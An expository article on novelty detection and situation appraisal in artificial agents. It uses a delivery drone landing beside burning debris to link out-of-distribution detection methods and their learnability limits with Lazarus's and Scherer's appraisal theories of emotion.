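# Novelty Detection and Situation Appraisal in Artificial Agents

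## What it means for an agent to notice and appraise a situation

Novelty detection means recognising that a situation differs from those a system was designed for, was trained on or has met before. Situation appraisal comes next, and means working out how the situation affects the system's goals and whether the system can cope. An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a warehouse robot, a program that plays a video game or a language model that books flights through a web browser. Both abilities matter because engineers can train and test an agent on only a finite number of situations, and it will eventually meet others.

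Most work on detection comes from machine learning and robotics. The word "appraisal" comes from psychology, where researchers have used it since the 1960s to explain why the same event frightens one person and leaves another calm.

### A drone above a landing pad

*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) describes a drone that delivers packages in a city. One part of its software estimates the drone's position and surroundings, another predicts what nearby people and aircraft will do, a planner chooses a course, and low-level controllers drive the propellers. Together these parts make up the drone's policy, the rule by which an agent turns observations into actions. A policy can also be a single neural network, like the one that turns observations into movements for the household robot arms in the same paper.

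The drone may also have a world model, which an agent uses to predict the results of its actions. Here it could be a learned model of the drone's own flight that predicts where the drone will be in half a second, given the power sent to each propeller. The 2022 paper points out that as the motors slowly degrade, such a model's predictions can become dangerously inaccurate. The novelty can therefore come from a change in the drone itself, even if nothing in front of the camera has changed.

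To tell whether something is unfamiliar, the drone needs a record of what is ordinary. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) assume a store of nominal data, meaning observations from operation in which the robot was safe and reliable. Nearly all of these observations will be mundane, and they will leave out many harmless things that the camera never recorded. Novelty is therefore always relative to a particular agent and its history. Engineers often call unfamiliar inputs out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlikely to have come from the process that produced the training data, though according to the 2022 paper the field has no agreed definition.

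Suppose the drone is descending towards its pad. Its designers have to determine whether whatever it meets there is unfamiliar, whether it matters to the goal, and what the drone should do.

Suppose someone has put up a new poster beside the pad. The poster is unfamiliar because no recorded flight shows one, but it doesn't affect the landing, so the drone should land. A strong gust of wind is familiar but dangerous. The records may hold hundreds of gusts, so a detector that looks for unfamiliar readings is unlikely to flag another, yet a gust can push a drone that is a metre above the pad into a railing. Burning debris on the pad, an example from the 2024 paper, is both unfamiliar and dangerous. The paper adds that the drone may be able to land on the debris. The landing software can work as designed and estimate the pad's position with high confidence, and the landing would still be a disaster.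 That is a good reason to accept the 2022 paper's main argument that engineers should judge the competence of the whole system, not the accuracy of one component.

Once the drone has recognised that the debris is dangerous, it still has to choose a response. If it has enough battery to reach a grassy field nearby, it can land there. If the battery is almost empty, it may have to land on the nearest clear patch of pavement or hand control to a person. These responses are fallbacks, safe behaviours that engineers have prepared in advance. The right one depends on facts unrelated to how strange the debris looks, such as how much charge is left.

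A drone that treated every unfamiliar sight as a danger would abandon deliveries because of harmless things such as posters. Sinha and colleagues built their 2024 system to avoid this. A fast detector compares each observation with the stored nominal data and computes a novelty score, which rises as the observation looks less like that data. When the score passes a threshold, the detector raises an alarm, which means only that the system will treat the situation as novel. A large language model then uses a text description of the scene to assess whether there is a hazard. Meanwhile, the drone keeps to a course from which it can still either carry on or reach a fallback. The model then selects either continuing as before or one of the fallbacks.

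### Lazarus and the idea of appraisal

Psychologists came to the second question, whether an event matters, by studying stress. Lazarus (1993) recalls in *From Psychological Stress to the Emotions* that experiments in the 1950s kept giving unreliable results. The same stressful conditions upset some people badly and others hardly at all, and impaired some people's performance while improving others'.

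In the 1960s, Richard Lazarus and his colleagues showed volunteers distressing films, including a workshop safety film with bloody accidents, while recording their heart rate, skin conductance and reports of stress. Some viewers first heard a recorded passage meant to influence how they interpreted the film. One kind of passage denied that anyone had been hurt or explained that the accidents were staged. Another encouraged detachment by presenting the film as safety instruction, and a third emphasized the pain and harm. Compared with viewers the experimenters had not tried to influence, those who heard the denial or detachment passages had markedly weaker stress reactions, and those who heard the threatening passage had stronger ones.

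Everyone saw the same pictures, so the difference must have come from what viewers took them to mean. The detachment passage is arguably better evidence of this than the passage saying the accidents were staged, because a viewer who believes they were staged also has different facts to go on. Smith and Lazarus (1990), in *Emotion and Adaptation*, later drew this distinction between knowledge and appraisal. Knowledge is what a person believes is happening, and appraisal is how the person evaluates what that means for their own well-being. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts and still feel different emotions.

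Smith and Lazarus divide appraisal in two. Primary appraisal concerns whether and how an event is relevant to the person's well-being. Secondary appraisal concerns the person's resources and options for coping with it. Each has components, and an example from *Appraisal Theories of Emotion*, a woman who cannot sleep because of her neighbour, is enough to show all six:

- Primary appraisal covers motivational relevance (she cares about sleeping) and motivational congruence (the noise thwarts what she wants).
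- Secondary appraisal covers accountability (she blames the neighbour), problem-focused coping potential (could she get him to stop?), emotion-focused coping potential (could she learn to live with it?) and future expectancy (is he about to move out anyway?).

Secondary appraisal can completely change the character of an event. Lazarus calls a difficult demand a challenge when people feel confident of meeting it, and he associates challenge with exhilaration and often outstanding performance. He calls the anticipation of harm a threat, and says it may seriously block thinking.

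Psychologists call each dimension of such an evaluation an appraisal variable. According to *Appraisal Theories of Emotion*, most theories include goal relevance, goal congruence, certainty, agency (who or what caused the event) and coping potential. Only some add novelty, which is missing from the six components above. Lazarus observed in 1993 that only one appraisal theorist, Klaus Scherer, treated appraisal as a sequence of questions, although the words "primary" and "secondary" suggest an order in time. Scherer's theory is therefore the most similar to an engineer's pipeline.

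### Scherer's ordered checks

In Scherer's component process model, evaluating an event triggers an emotion, which is a set of coordinated changes in thinking, bodily state, expression, readiness to act and feeling. *A systems approach to appraisal mechanisms in emotion* (Sander, Grandjean and Scherer, 2005) divides the evaluation into four stages containing thirteen narrower checks.

| Stage | Question | Checks |
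|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does this event affect me or my group? | Novelty, intrinsic pleasantness, goal relevance |
| Implications | What will follow, and how will it affect my well-being and goals? | Cause, probability of outcomes, discrepancy from expectation, goal conduciveness, urgency |
| Coping potential | Can I deal with the consequences or adjust to them? | Control, power, adjustment |
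| Normative significance | How does this fit my self-image and my group's norms? | Internal standards, external standards |

The novelty check assesses how suddenly an event begins, whether the person has met it before, and whether past regularities made it predictable. Intrinsic pleasantness depends on the thing itself, regardless of what the person wants at the time. It differs from goal conduciveness, which is how much an event helps or blocks a goal. *Conscious experience and emotion* (2026) illustrates the difference with a bar of chocolate, which is pleasant in itself but can still make someone on a diet feel bad.

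Sander and colleagues illustrate the later stages of appraisal with a flowerpot that hits someone on the head. The victim wants to know who threw it and why, and how likely another one is. If the victim's partner often throws potted plants, the event departs less from expectation. Control is the extent to which people or animals could influence the event, which is low if a hurricane is throwing the pots and higher if a person is. Power is the victim's own ability to change the situation through strength, money, knowledge or help from others. A victim with neither control nor power can still adjust by accepting that they will sometimes be hit. Norms also matter, since throwing pots may arouse less indignation where it is an old local custom in marital quarrels.

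Different results on the checks produce different emotions. The textbook page *Summary of Cognitive Appraisal Theory* reproduces the predicted profiles. Those for fear and hot anger begin similarly, with a sudden, unfamiliar and unpredictable event that obstructs a goal. They differ in coping potential, where power is very low for fear and high for hot anger.

Novelty is checked first mainly because the check takes little processing. Sander and colleagues argue that an organism should reserve intensive processing for events that are relevant to it, so the relevance stage works as a filter. Within that stage, a novelty check can be as simple as a reaction to a sudden noise or a comparison with memory. Goal relevance requires weighing an event's possible consequences against many expectations, and they call it the most complex part of relevance detection and "rather badly understood". The later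 stages also depend on the earlier ones, because an organism must know what it faces before it can judge whether it will cope. *Anxiety from a Phylogenetic Perspective* also reports an evolutionary argument, Scherer's view that the most basic checks come first and exist even in very simple organisms.

In Scherer's model, all the checks run at the same time, and they run again as the situation changes. The fixed order is the order in which they reach results firm enough to act on. Brain recordings give this some support. *Spatiotemporal pattern of appraising social and emotional relevance* cites work that found a response to novelty 200 to 300 milliseconds after a stimulus and a response to pleasantness at 300 to 400 milliseconds. But the volunteers in that work saw a few new items among many repeated ones, and the timings cover only the first two checks.

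### The checks applied to burning debris

*The Novelty Appraisal of the Feeling of Risk in Vehicles* reduces the sequence to four questions about a traffic event: whether it is unfamiliar, whether it is unpleasant, whether it hinders the person's goal, and whether the person can cope with it. The drone can use the longer sequence.

When the pad comes into view, the debris is novel because it looks like nothing in the nominal data and nothing earlier in the flight made it predictable. Pleasantness has no obvious counterpart in a machine. The nearest might be a fixed limit, such as a temperature the drone must avoid whatever its mission. Goal relevance is high because the drone has to land on this pad. The same fire on a roof across the street would matter much less.

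The implications come next. The cause matters insofar as it affects how long the fire will last. Landing would very likely damage the drone and its parcel. The scene conflicts with the expectation of a clear pad, and the fire blocks the delivery. Urgency depends on the remaining battery. As for coping potential, people have some control over the event because they could put the fire out. The drone has no power over the fire, but it does have the power to fly to the grassy field, and the delivery service can adjust to a late parcel.

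The last check is against norms. Internal standards are hard to translate to a drone because it has no self-esteem. External standards are easier, since regulators set safety requirements for delivery drones, and landing in the field might break one. If landing there breaks no rule, the drone should divert to the field.

### Similar sequences from different aims

The engineers who put detection before evaluation did so for practical reasons, not to model emotion. In 2024, Sinha and colleagues wanted a fast-moving drone to use a language model's judgement of hazards, but the model was too slow to consult at every moment, so they needed a quick test of when to consult it. They compare their design with the psychological distinction between fast intuition and slow deliberation, which is a different theory from appraisal. Psychologists were trying to explain why people have the emotions they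 do. Smith and Lazarus start from an organism that must detect when circumstances bear on its needs and then act on them, and Scherer (2010), in a chapter of *Theoretical approaches to the study of emotion in humans and machines*, describes emotion as a mechanism for adapting to surroundings that keep changing. Animals and drones both have limited time and processing capacity, which favours a quick, simple filter before a slower, more demanding evaluation.

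Scherer's model still fully evaluates a familiar event if it affects an important goal, whereas in the 2024 system only unfamiliarity triggers the slow reasoning. A strong but familiar gust would never reach the language model, so the flight controller alone would have to keep the drone off the railing.

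## Deciding what counts as novel

Before choosing a detector, a designer has to decide what it should find. Defining novelty as "unlike the nominal data" leaves open which record to compare with, how much to compare at once, and how long a difference must last.

Something can be novel relative to one agent's experience or to the environment as it used to be. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, point out that defining novelty by an agent's experience shows how prepared that agent is. But two agents with different histories never meet quite the same novelty, so researchers comparing agents need a definition that refers only to the environment.

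A novelty detector can score a single observation, a transition (a state, an action and the state that follows) or a whole episode such as one delivery. The choice limits what it can find. A photograph taken from a drone with weak motors looks ordinary, but the transition doesn't, because the drone climbs less than it should for the power it uses. A drone that circles the pad five times before landing may make only ordinary movements, so only the complete flight looks odd.

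As for duration, *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) assumes that changes are sudden but then reasonably stable. This assumption suits an agent that responds by learning, since there is little point in relearning how to fly because of one corrupted camera frame. It suits a safety monitor less well, because a bird that crosses the pad for two seconds can still bring the drone down.

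### Novelty in the world, the observations and the agent

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, separate three places where novelty can occur. The world has a state. Sensors and their processing turn that state into an observation, and the agent turns the observation into an internal state and an action. The framework also includes an experience record $E$ of every world state the agent has been through, whether or not the agent remembers it. A new world state $w'$ is a world novelty if

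$$\min_{w \in E} D(w, w') > \delta$$

where $D$ measures dissimilarity and $\delta$ is a threshold. In words, even the most similar state in the agent's experience differs from the new one by more than the threshold allows. Observation novelty has the same form, but $D$ then compares what the sensors deliver. Agent novelty occurs when the agent cannot match an observation to any of its internal states, or assigns it to a state reserved for novel inputs. An agent that confidently mistakes burning debris for a clear pad therefore has no agent novelty at all.

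Boult and colleagues take task performance into account in two ways. Their dissimilarity measure depends on the task, so two states that differ only in ways irrelevant to the task can have a dissimilarity of zero. They also define regret as the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best possible action.

The researchers tested this on CartPole, a standard problem in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent observes the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole, but not gravity or the strength of its own push. To compare an old world with a new one, the researchers start both from the same observed state and apply the action that an expert on the old world would choose. They then average the squared difference between the two resulting observations over the states encountered in the new world, which roughly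 measures how wrong the old expert's predictions have become.

Prediction error alone is a poor guide to whether a change will hurt performance. Changing the strength of the push made the predictions wrong, but within reasonable limits the expert balanced the pole as well as before. Changes in gravity were similarly harmless. A steady sideways force did hurt performance, because it changes which way the agent should push, and performance fell further as the force grew.

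Boult and colleagues begin their paper with puzzles that the framework can answer, such as whether a noticeable change that doesn't affect the task is a novelty. If the dissimilarity measure doesn't register the change, it isn't a novelty. If the measure registers the change and regret stays near zero, it is what they call a managed novelty, like altered gravity in CartPole. The second answer seems safer for the poster beside the drone's pad. They warn against deciding too confidently in advance what matters to a task, and a measure that excluded everything printed on paper would also exclude a notice that the pad was closed.

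A random sensor error can also produce a novel observation of an unchanged world. They call this faux novelty, and their example is a transmission glitch in a static scene that the agent has already viewed. In the opposite case, imperceptible novelty, the world has changed but the observations haven't, so the agent cannot react to the change directly.

The framework is more useful for evaluating an agent than for running one, because only someone with the full experience record and the true dissimilarity measure can establish that a world state is novel, and regret is known only after the agent has acted. Regret can also be zero when the agent fails. If the sideways force in CartPole exceeds the agent's push, the pole falls whatever the agent does, so the best action loses as much as any other and the formula gives zero regret. The same could happen with a drone in a hurricane, which is a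 reason to record the loss as well.

### Unfamiliar things and familiar things out of place

*AI Autonomy* (Liu, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022) defines absolute novelty as something the agent has never seen before, such as a tiger for an agent that knows only dogs and chickens. The agent scores how different the tiger is from each known class and classifies it as novel if the lowest score reaches a threshold.

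A contextual novelty is something familiar in a familiar setting where it was very unlikely to appear, such as a deer on a crowded city street. The lowest-score method would miss the deer because it closely matches the class "deer". Detecting it requires an estimate of $P(x \mid Q)$, the probability of meeting $x$ in the context $Q$. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (Liu, Robertson and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, called this surprise and held that something seen before is not novel. Flagging the deer as novel would therefore be correct under the later definition but a false alarm under the earlier one.

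The 2021 paper also distinguishes novelty from concept drift, in which the inputs stay the same but the right answer changes. Suppose a city uses a yellow cross to mark open landing pads, then starts using it to mark closed ones. Images of the cross look the same as before, so comparing them with the nominal data cannot reveal the change.

### Novelty as a change to the environment

Researchers who build tests need to produce novelty on purpose, so they tend to classify it by what has changed. SAIL-ON, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, defined novelty as a situation that violates an assumption in the agent's model of the external world. Its working group sorted novelties into eight categories. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) adds one example of each to the video game Angry Birds, where the player shoots birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs.

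| Category | What changes | Example in NovPhy |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | A thing without goals | A pig or block has a new colour |
| Agents | Another entity with goals | A fan blows objects sideways |
| Actions | What another agent does | An updraught, which the game treats as an agent, pushes harder |
| Relations | A fixed relationship between entities | The slingshot is on the right, not the left |
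| Interactions | How entities affect one another | Round wooden blocks become magnetic |
| Environments | A condition of the whole setting | Gravity is inverted |
| Goals | What another agent is trying to do | The updraught starts pushing objects down |
| Events | A change of state that no agent chose | A storm begins after the first bird dies |

The working group called this list a hierarchy, but Molineaux and colleagues note that the name is historical and that no category ranks above another. They also report that different groups used different standards when applying the informal definitions. Their formal definitions settle some doubtful cases. For example, a new object of an existing type doesn't count as object novelty, and neither does a new type that doesn't affect how the environment works or the agent's score.

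Langley defines novelty as a transformation of the environment and describes four kinds, which can be illustrated with an underwater vehicle that leaves its usual coast:

- A spatio-temporal transformation alters the setting, as when currents reverse.
- A structural transformation adds or removes kinds of things, such as an unfamiliar kelp that fouls the propellers.
- A process transformation alters how things behave over time, as when chemical reactions near a volcanic vent start to degrade the batteries.
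- A constraint transformation alters which situations can occur, or which goals and norms other agents follow.

This approach lets experimenters introduce the same change for every agent and test predictions about it. Langley, for example, hypothesizes that agents will recover more easily from new kinds of things than from new processes. Boult and colleagues object that any theory that generates novelties must be incomplete, because a fixed set of worlds and transformations is itself a closed world. This is a fair objection to treating such a list as a definition of all novelty, but a weaker one to using it for experiments, which have to leave out some changes anyway.

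### Why a detector needs assumptions

A good definition of novelty doesn't guarantee that a detector can learn to apply it. The detector usually learns from nominal data alone, with no examples of what it must reject, and researchers have proved several limits on what it can learn this way.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that for every novelty score there is some kind of novelty it detects no better than chance, even if the designer knows the familiar distribution exactly. A score reduces a whole image to one number, and different collections of images can produce the same spread of numbers. Suppose the nominal flights pass over a hundred equally common rooftops, and the score depends only on how probable each rooftop is. If the drone moves to a district where every roof is a copy of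 the same one of those rooftops, each image still gets the same score, so alarms are no more frequent than before. Another score might detect this change but would miss a different one. The proof applies to judging one observation at a time, so a monitor that counted rooftops over a thousand images could still detect the change.

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that no learning method can get as close as desired to the best available detector for all possible familiar and novel data, however much nominal data it has. One obstacle is overlap, meaning inputs that could be either familiar or novel. Imagine a dark patch on a pad that could be wet concrete, which is in the records, or ice, which isn't. The best detector accepts dark patches if ice is rare and rejects them if ice is common. The nominal data contain no ice in either case, so the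 learning method produces the same detector from the same data, and that detector must be wrong in one of the two cases.

Even when familiar and novel data never overlap, no learning method can succeed in general if that is all it can assume, as Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. Any finite set of records leaves gaps between the examples, and an input that falls in a gap could be something familiar that the camera missed or something new. Adjusting the alarm threshold doesn't help either. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) obtained similar impossibility results for a threshold-free measure that depends only on whether familiar inputs rank above novel ones.

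Garov and Chaudhuri also found assumptions that make learning possible. The easiest to picture is a minimum gap, where every novel input is more than some distance $\tau$ from every familiar one. A detector can safely accept anything within $\tau$ of a familiar example, because nothing novel can be that close. Its only mistakes are false alarms, which become rarer as more familiar examples are recorded. If the familiar data also lie within a region of known size, the designer can calculate in advance how many examples will be enough. Learning is also possible without a minimum gap if familiar and novel data don't overlap and the probability density of one of them varies smoothly enough.

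Nobody can determine the value of $\tau$ from the nominal data, however, because they contain no examples from the other side of the gap. Whoever chooses it must assume how different burning debris will look from a clear pad. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Detectors still do reasonably well on many benchmarks, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest this may be because the benchmark data have favourable properties such as a gap. If so, a high score is evidence that a detector will find novelties like those in the benchmark, but much weaker evidence that it will find other kinds.

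### Four changes to the drone's world

The definitions give different answers for ordinary cases. The table applies them to a new poster beside the pad, a single camera frame full of static, motors that wear out over a year, and a delivery van parked on the pad.

| Change | Boult and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | SAIL-ON categories | Langley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | Managed novelty, if the dissimilarity measure registers posters | Absolute novelty | None in the formal version, because the poster affects nothing | Structural transformation, but performance doesn't suffer |
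| Static | Faux novelty | One-off anomaly that needs no new class | None | None, because the environment hasn't changed |
| Worn motors | Depends on the experience record | Closest to concept drift | Arguably an event | Process transformation, but not a sudden one |
| Parked van | World and observation novelty, with regret if the drone tries to land | Contextual novelty | Relation, if vans now park there regularly | Constraint transformation, if vans may now park there |

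The definitions disagree about the poster because it is harmless. Langley's statement of the learning problem covers only changes that degrade performance, so it excludes the poster, whereas Liu and colleagues' score would flag it regardless. The definitions disagree about the static because some locate novelty in the observation and others in the environment. In either case the drone has to deal with the bad frame, but it should take another picture rather than relearn what the pad looks like. A van that stops for only five minutes still blocks the landing, even though it leaves the rules of the environment unchanged.

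The motors are the most troublesome case. Boult and colleagues compare each new state with the most similar one in the agent's experience, which grows every day. If the motors lose a tiny amount of power with each flight, each new state will always closely resemble a recent one. The dissimilarity may then never pass the threshold, even when the drone can barely climb. A designer can prevent this by also comparing the drone's transitions with a fixed record from when the motors were new.

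## Choosing a signal of unfamiliarity

A drone in flight has only its nominal data and its latest readings. Engineers have to compute a novelty score from these, without the true dissimilarity measure or a list of what has changed in the world. They can compare an observation with the nominal data, so that burning debris on a pad scores high because no stored image resembles it. Or they can compare an event with the world model's prediction, so that worn motors score high because the drone climbs less than predicted. Either approach can miss a change that the other would catch.

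Researchers usually rate a novelty score by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous moment scores higher than a randomly chosen nominal one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything lower means that nominal moments tend to score higher than anomalous ones.

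### Comparing an observation with nominal data

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a set of readings lies from the average, allowing for how much each reading normally varies and which readings rise and fall together. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a framework for testing detectors, use the squared form:

$$z = (x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

Here $x$ is the list of current readings, $\mu$ is their average in the nominal data, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records the usual variation. (In practice engineers often add a small constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma$ to keep the calculation stable.)

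Suppose a climbing drone uses 60% of its motor power on average and rises at 2 metres per second. The standard deviations are 10 percentage points and 0.5 metres per second, and the correlation is 0.8 because more power usually means a faster climb. Then

$$\mu = \begin{pmatrix}60\\2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}100&4\\4&0.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix}0.25&-4\\-4&100\end{pmatrix}$$

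Now the drone uses 70% power but rises at only 1.5 metres per second. Each reading is one standard deviation from its average, so neither is remarkable by itself. The score is

$$z=\frac{0.25\cdot 10^2-2\cdot 4\cdot 10\cdot(-0.5)+100\cdot(-0.5)^2}{9}=\frac{25+40+25}{9}=10$$

If the drone had climbed at 2.5 metres per second instead, the middle term would have been −40 and the score about 1.1. The slow climb scores nine times as high because extra power and a slower climb rarely occur together.

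The method assumes that nominal readings form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. If a drone spends half its time hovering and half cruising at 10 metres per second, its speed averages 5, so the method gives its lowest score to a speed at which the drone almost never flies.

Kernel density estimation avoids this by placing a small hump of probability around each of the $n$ nominal observations and adding the humps together:

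$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{n h^d}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right),\qquad z=-\log \hat p(x)$$

The function $K$ sets the shape of each hump, $h$ sets its width, and $d$ is the number of readings in each observation. Hovering and cruising now have separate humps, with a gap between them. But data become sparse as the number of readings grows. With hundreds of readings, even an ordinary observation may lie far from every hump, and the result depends heavily on the chosen width.

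Low density can also mean that something is rare but ordinary. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2023), Haider, Roscher and colleagues trained agents to control four simulated machines by reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards by trial and error. They disturbed each machine partway through an episode, for example by changing its mass or adding to its motor commands. For disturbances of about 1%, a score from a single bell-shaped density had an AUC of 0.27 on CartPole and 0.23 on Pusher, a robot arm that pushes an object.

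Those results are much worse than guessing. Episodes in both tasks begin with the machine moving briefly from its starting position to a stable one, where it stays. The nominal data contain few observations of that movement, so the detector scored it as more unfamiliar than the later period, when the machine was disturbed but stable. Missing the disturbances did no harm because they barely changed the agents' rewards, but a drone with such a detector might raise an alarm at every take-off.

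An autoencoder is a neural network with two parts, an encoder $f$ that compresses its input and a decoder $g$ that tries to restore the original. Engineers train it on nominal data alone and use the reconstruction error as the score:

$$z=\lVert x-g(f(x))\rVert^2$$

An autoencoder can signal unfamiliarity only if it restores familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly, but powerful autoencoders sometimes restore both well. A network that has learned to redraw edges and colours in general may reproduce burning debris as accurately as a clear pad.

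Random network distillation uses two networks. The first, $r$, has random weights that never change, so its outputs mean nothing. Engineers train the second, $\hat r$, to imitate those outputs on nominal data, and the score is the imitation error:

$$z=\lVert \hat r(x)-r(x)\rVert^2$$

The second network, $\hat r$, is trained to imitate the random network $r$ only on familiar inputs, so it should imitate badly on others. Researchers first used the method to reward game-playing agents for reaching places they had rarely visited. Because $r$ always gives the same output for the same input, randomness in the world cannot make the target harder to learn. But $\hat r$ may still imitate well on unfamiliar input. If it learns the random function too well, it will match $r$ everywhere, and $r$ may barely respond to the one detail that matters.

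An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network produces to represent an input, so that similar inputs get similar lists. An agent can store the embeddings $e_i$ of its nominal data and compare each new embedding $e$ with the closest one:

$$z=1-\max_i\frac{e\cdot e_i}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert e_i\rVert}$$

The fraction is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The drone system that Sinha and colleagues built in 2024 uses such a score. One close match is enough for a low score, so a rare situation can look familiar if someone recorded it. The weak point is the embedding, because a network that learned to name objects may give a dry pad and an icy one almost identical embeddings.

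Tests on the same four machines give some support for comparing with individual examples. Haider and colleagues scored observations by their distance to the nearest nominal ones, though in the raw readings rather than in an embedding. Under severe disturbances, this score beat the single bell-shaped density on every machine, with an AUC of 0.92 against 0.69 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. However, it only partly avoided the take-off problem, with an AUC of 0.27 on CartPole when the disturbances were small.

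### Comparing an event with a prediction

The other approach needs a world model. Engineers train a network on nominal transitions $(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ to predict the next state $s_{t+1}$ from the current state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$.

Ensemble disagreement uses several such networks, each trained on a different random sample of the same transitions. The score is the spread of their $M$ predictions around the average prediction $\bar s_{t+1}$:

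$$z=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert \hat s^{(m)}_{t+1}-\bar s_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

The networks should agree where there is plenty of data and have more freedom to differ elsewhere. Since the formula doesn't include the actual next state, an agent can compute the disagreement before acting and avoid actions whose results are uncertain. For the same reason, disagreement is a poor way to detect changed physics. If a drone's motors weaken while it is hovering in a familiar place, the networks still receive familiar inputs and agree on a prediction that is now wrong.

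Haider and colleagues therefore compare predictions with what actually happened. Their probabilistic ensemble dynamics model works in four steps:

1. Five networks each predict an average and a variance for every reading in the next state.
2. The detector draws 200 samples from each network's prediction, giving 1,000 possible next states.
3. After the agent acts, the detector computes the mean squared difference between each possible state and the actual one.
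4. The smallest difference is the novelty score.

With $d$ readings, samples indexed by $k$ and networks by $b$, this is

$$z=\min_{b,k}\ \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(\hat s^{(b,k)}_{t+1,j}-s_{t+1,j}\right)^2$$

They take the minimum because one accurate sample is enough to show that the networks allowed for the outcome. With enough samples, one would in theory land near any outcome, however strange, but they saw no sign of this with 200 per network.

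Under severe disturbances, the prediction-error method had an AUC between 0.85 and 0.96 on the four machines. Scoring the same predictions by their spread alone gave an AUC of 0.49 on CartPole and 0.48 on Reacher, an arm that reaches for a target, compared with 0.96 and 0.89 for prediction error. The paper attributes this to the networks often making the same overconfident mistake. Under small disturbances, the prediction-error method was close to guessing, with an AUC of 0.47 to 0.58. The paper accepts this because the agents performed as well as before, which is reasonable for a monitor that should warn of failure but less so for one that should detect wear early.

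Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, predict from past observations without using the agent's actions. They adapted a network from *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which predicts the whole range of rewards an agent might collect and not just the average. A quantile is the value below which a given fraction of outcomes fall. A network that can supply any quantile on request can also produce random samples, since choosing the fraction at random gives a random outcome from the predicted range. They added a memory so that predictions could depend on earlier observations. Five networks produce eight samples each, and the score is the average difference between the $N=40$ samples and the actual observation $o_t$:

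$$z_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert o_t-\hat o_t^{(i)}\rVert_1$$

The method can also predict 10 or 20 steps ahead by feeding each prediction back in as input, which helps it detect slow changes. If a compass drifts by a hundredth of a degree at each step, a prediction from the previous reading is always nearly right, but one from 20 steps earlier is off by a fifth of a degree. However, the detector must wait 20 steps to check such a prediction. The longer horizon made detection considerably worse when a sensor suddenly shut down.

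Danesh and Fern tested sensor faults and changes in physics, such as altered gravity, on seven simulated machines. With one-step predictions, sensor faults were easier to detect than changes in physics on six of the seven. On the simulated four-legged robot Ant, the AUC was 1.00 for sensor faults and 0.78 for changes in physics. The detector also raised alarms at roughly 10% of ordinary moments, which Danesh and Fern consider far too many for practical use. Haider and colleagues could not reproduce the published results, and in their own tests with severe disturbances the method's AUC ranged from 0.42 to 0.67.

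### Events that are merely hard to predict

Randomness can cause large prediction errors even in familiar situations. Suppose a drone's landing leg sometimes touches a loose stone, and the drone tips 10 centimetres to the left or right with equal probability. A network that predicts a single outcome will learn to predict the average, which is no tipping. It will be wrong by 10 centimetres after every such landing, even if the nominal data contain hundreds of them. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* that the error may also come from a model that is too small, or from actions whose consequences are difficult to learn.

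A network that predicts a range of outcomes handles the stone better. Among 1,000 samples spread to either side, at least one should fall close to 10 centimetres, so the minimum error is small. The average error, which Danesh and Fern use, is larger because it includes the samples on the wrong side, even when the network considered the actual outcome quite likely.

An agent that accepts a wide range as normal can miss a real fault. If gusts regularly push a drone half a metre off course, a failing motor that moves it 30 centimetres will look normal. A designer can reduce this problem by giving the model wind measurements, so that it predicts a narrower range on calm days.

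### Why the agent's own actions matter

A drone partly determines what it will see next by choosing where to fly, whereas an image classifier is given its pictures. The drone's observations can therefore be fully understood only together with the actions that led to them.

A detector that ignores actions can mistake the agent's own behaviour for a change in the world. If the drone brakes hard to avoid a bird, a prediction based only on its previous positions will be badly wrong. A model that also receives the braking command will predict the sudden stop.

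It can also overlook a change that the agent has corrected. When a steady wind starts, a good flight controller tilts the drone into it to hold position, so the sequence of positions looks the same as on a calm day. Comparing commands with their results reveals the wind, because a tilt that should have moved the drone sideways now keeps it still. The slow climb in the Mahalanobis example stood out only because the readings included motor power.

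Giving a detector access to actions can make a large difference. In CartPole, severe disturbances reduced the agent's reward by only 2% because its policy compensated for them. Every detector without access to actions had an AUC of 0.55 or less. Adding actions to the nearest-neighbour score raised its AUC from 0.49 to 0.65, and the ensemble dynamics model, which predicts the direct result of each action, reached 0.96. Actions matter less when the fault is in the observations, which may be why Mittag and colleagues gained only 0.010 from including them in a test where three of the four faults corrupted the recorded readings.

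### Bayesian surprise and a bound without a threshold

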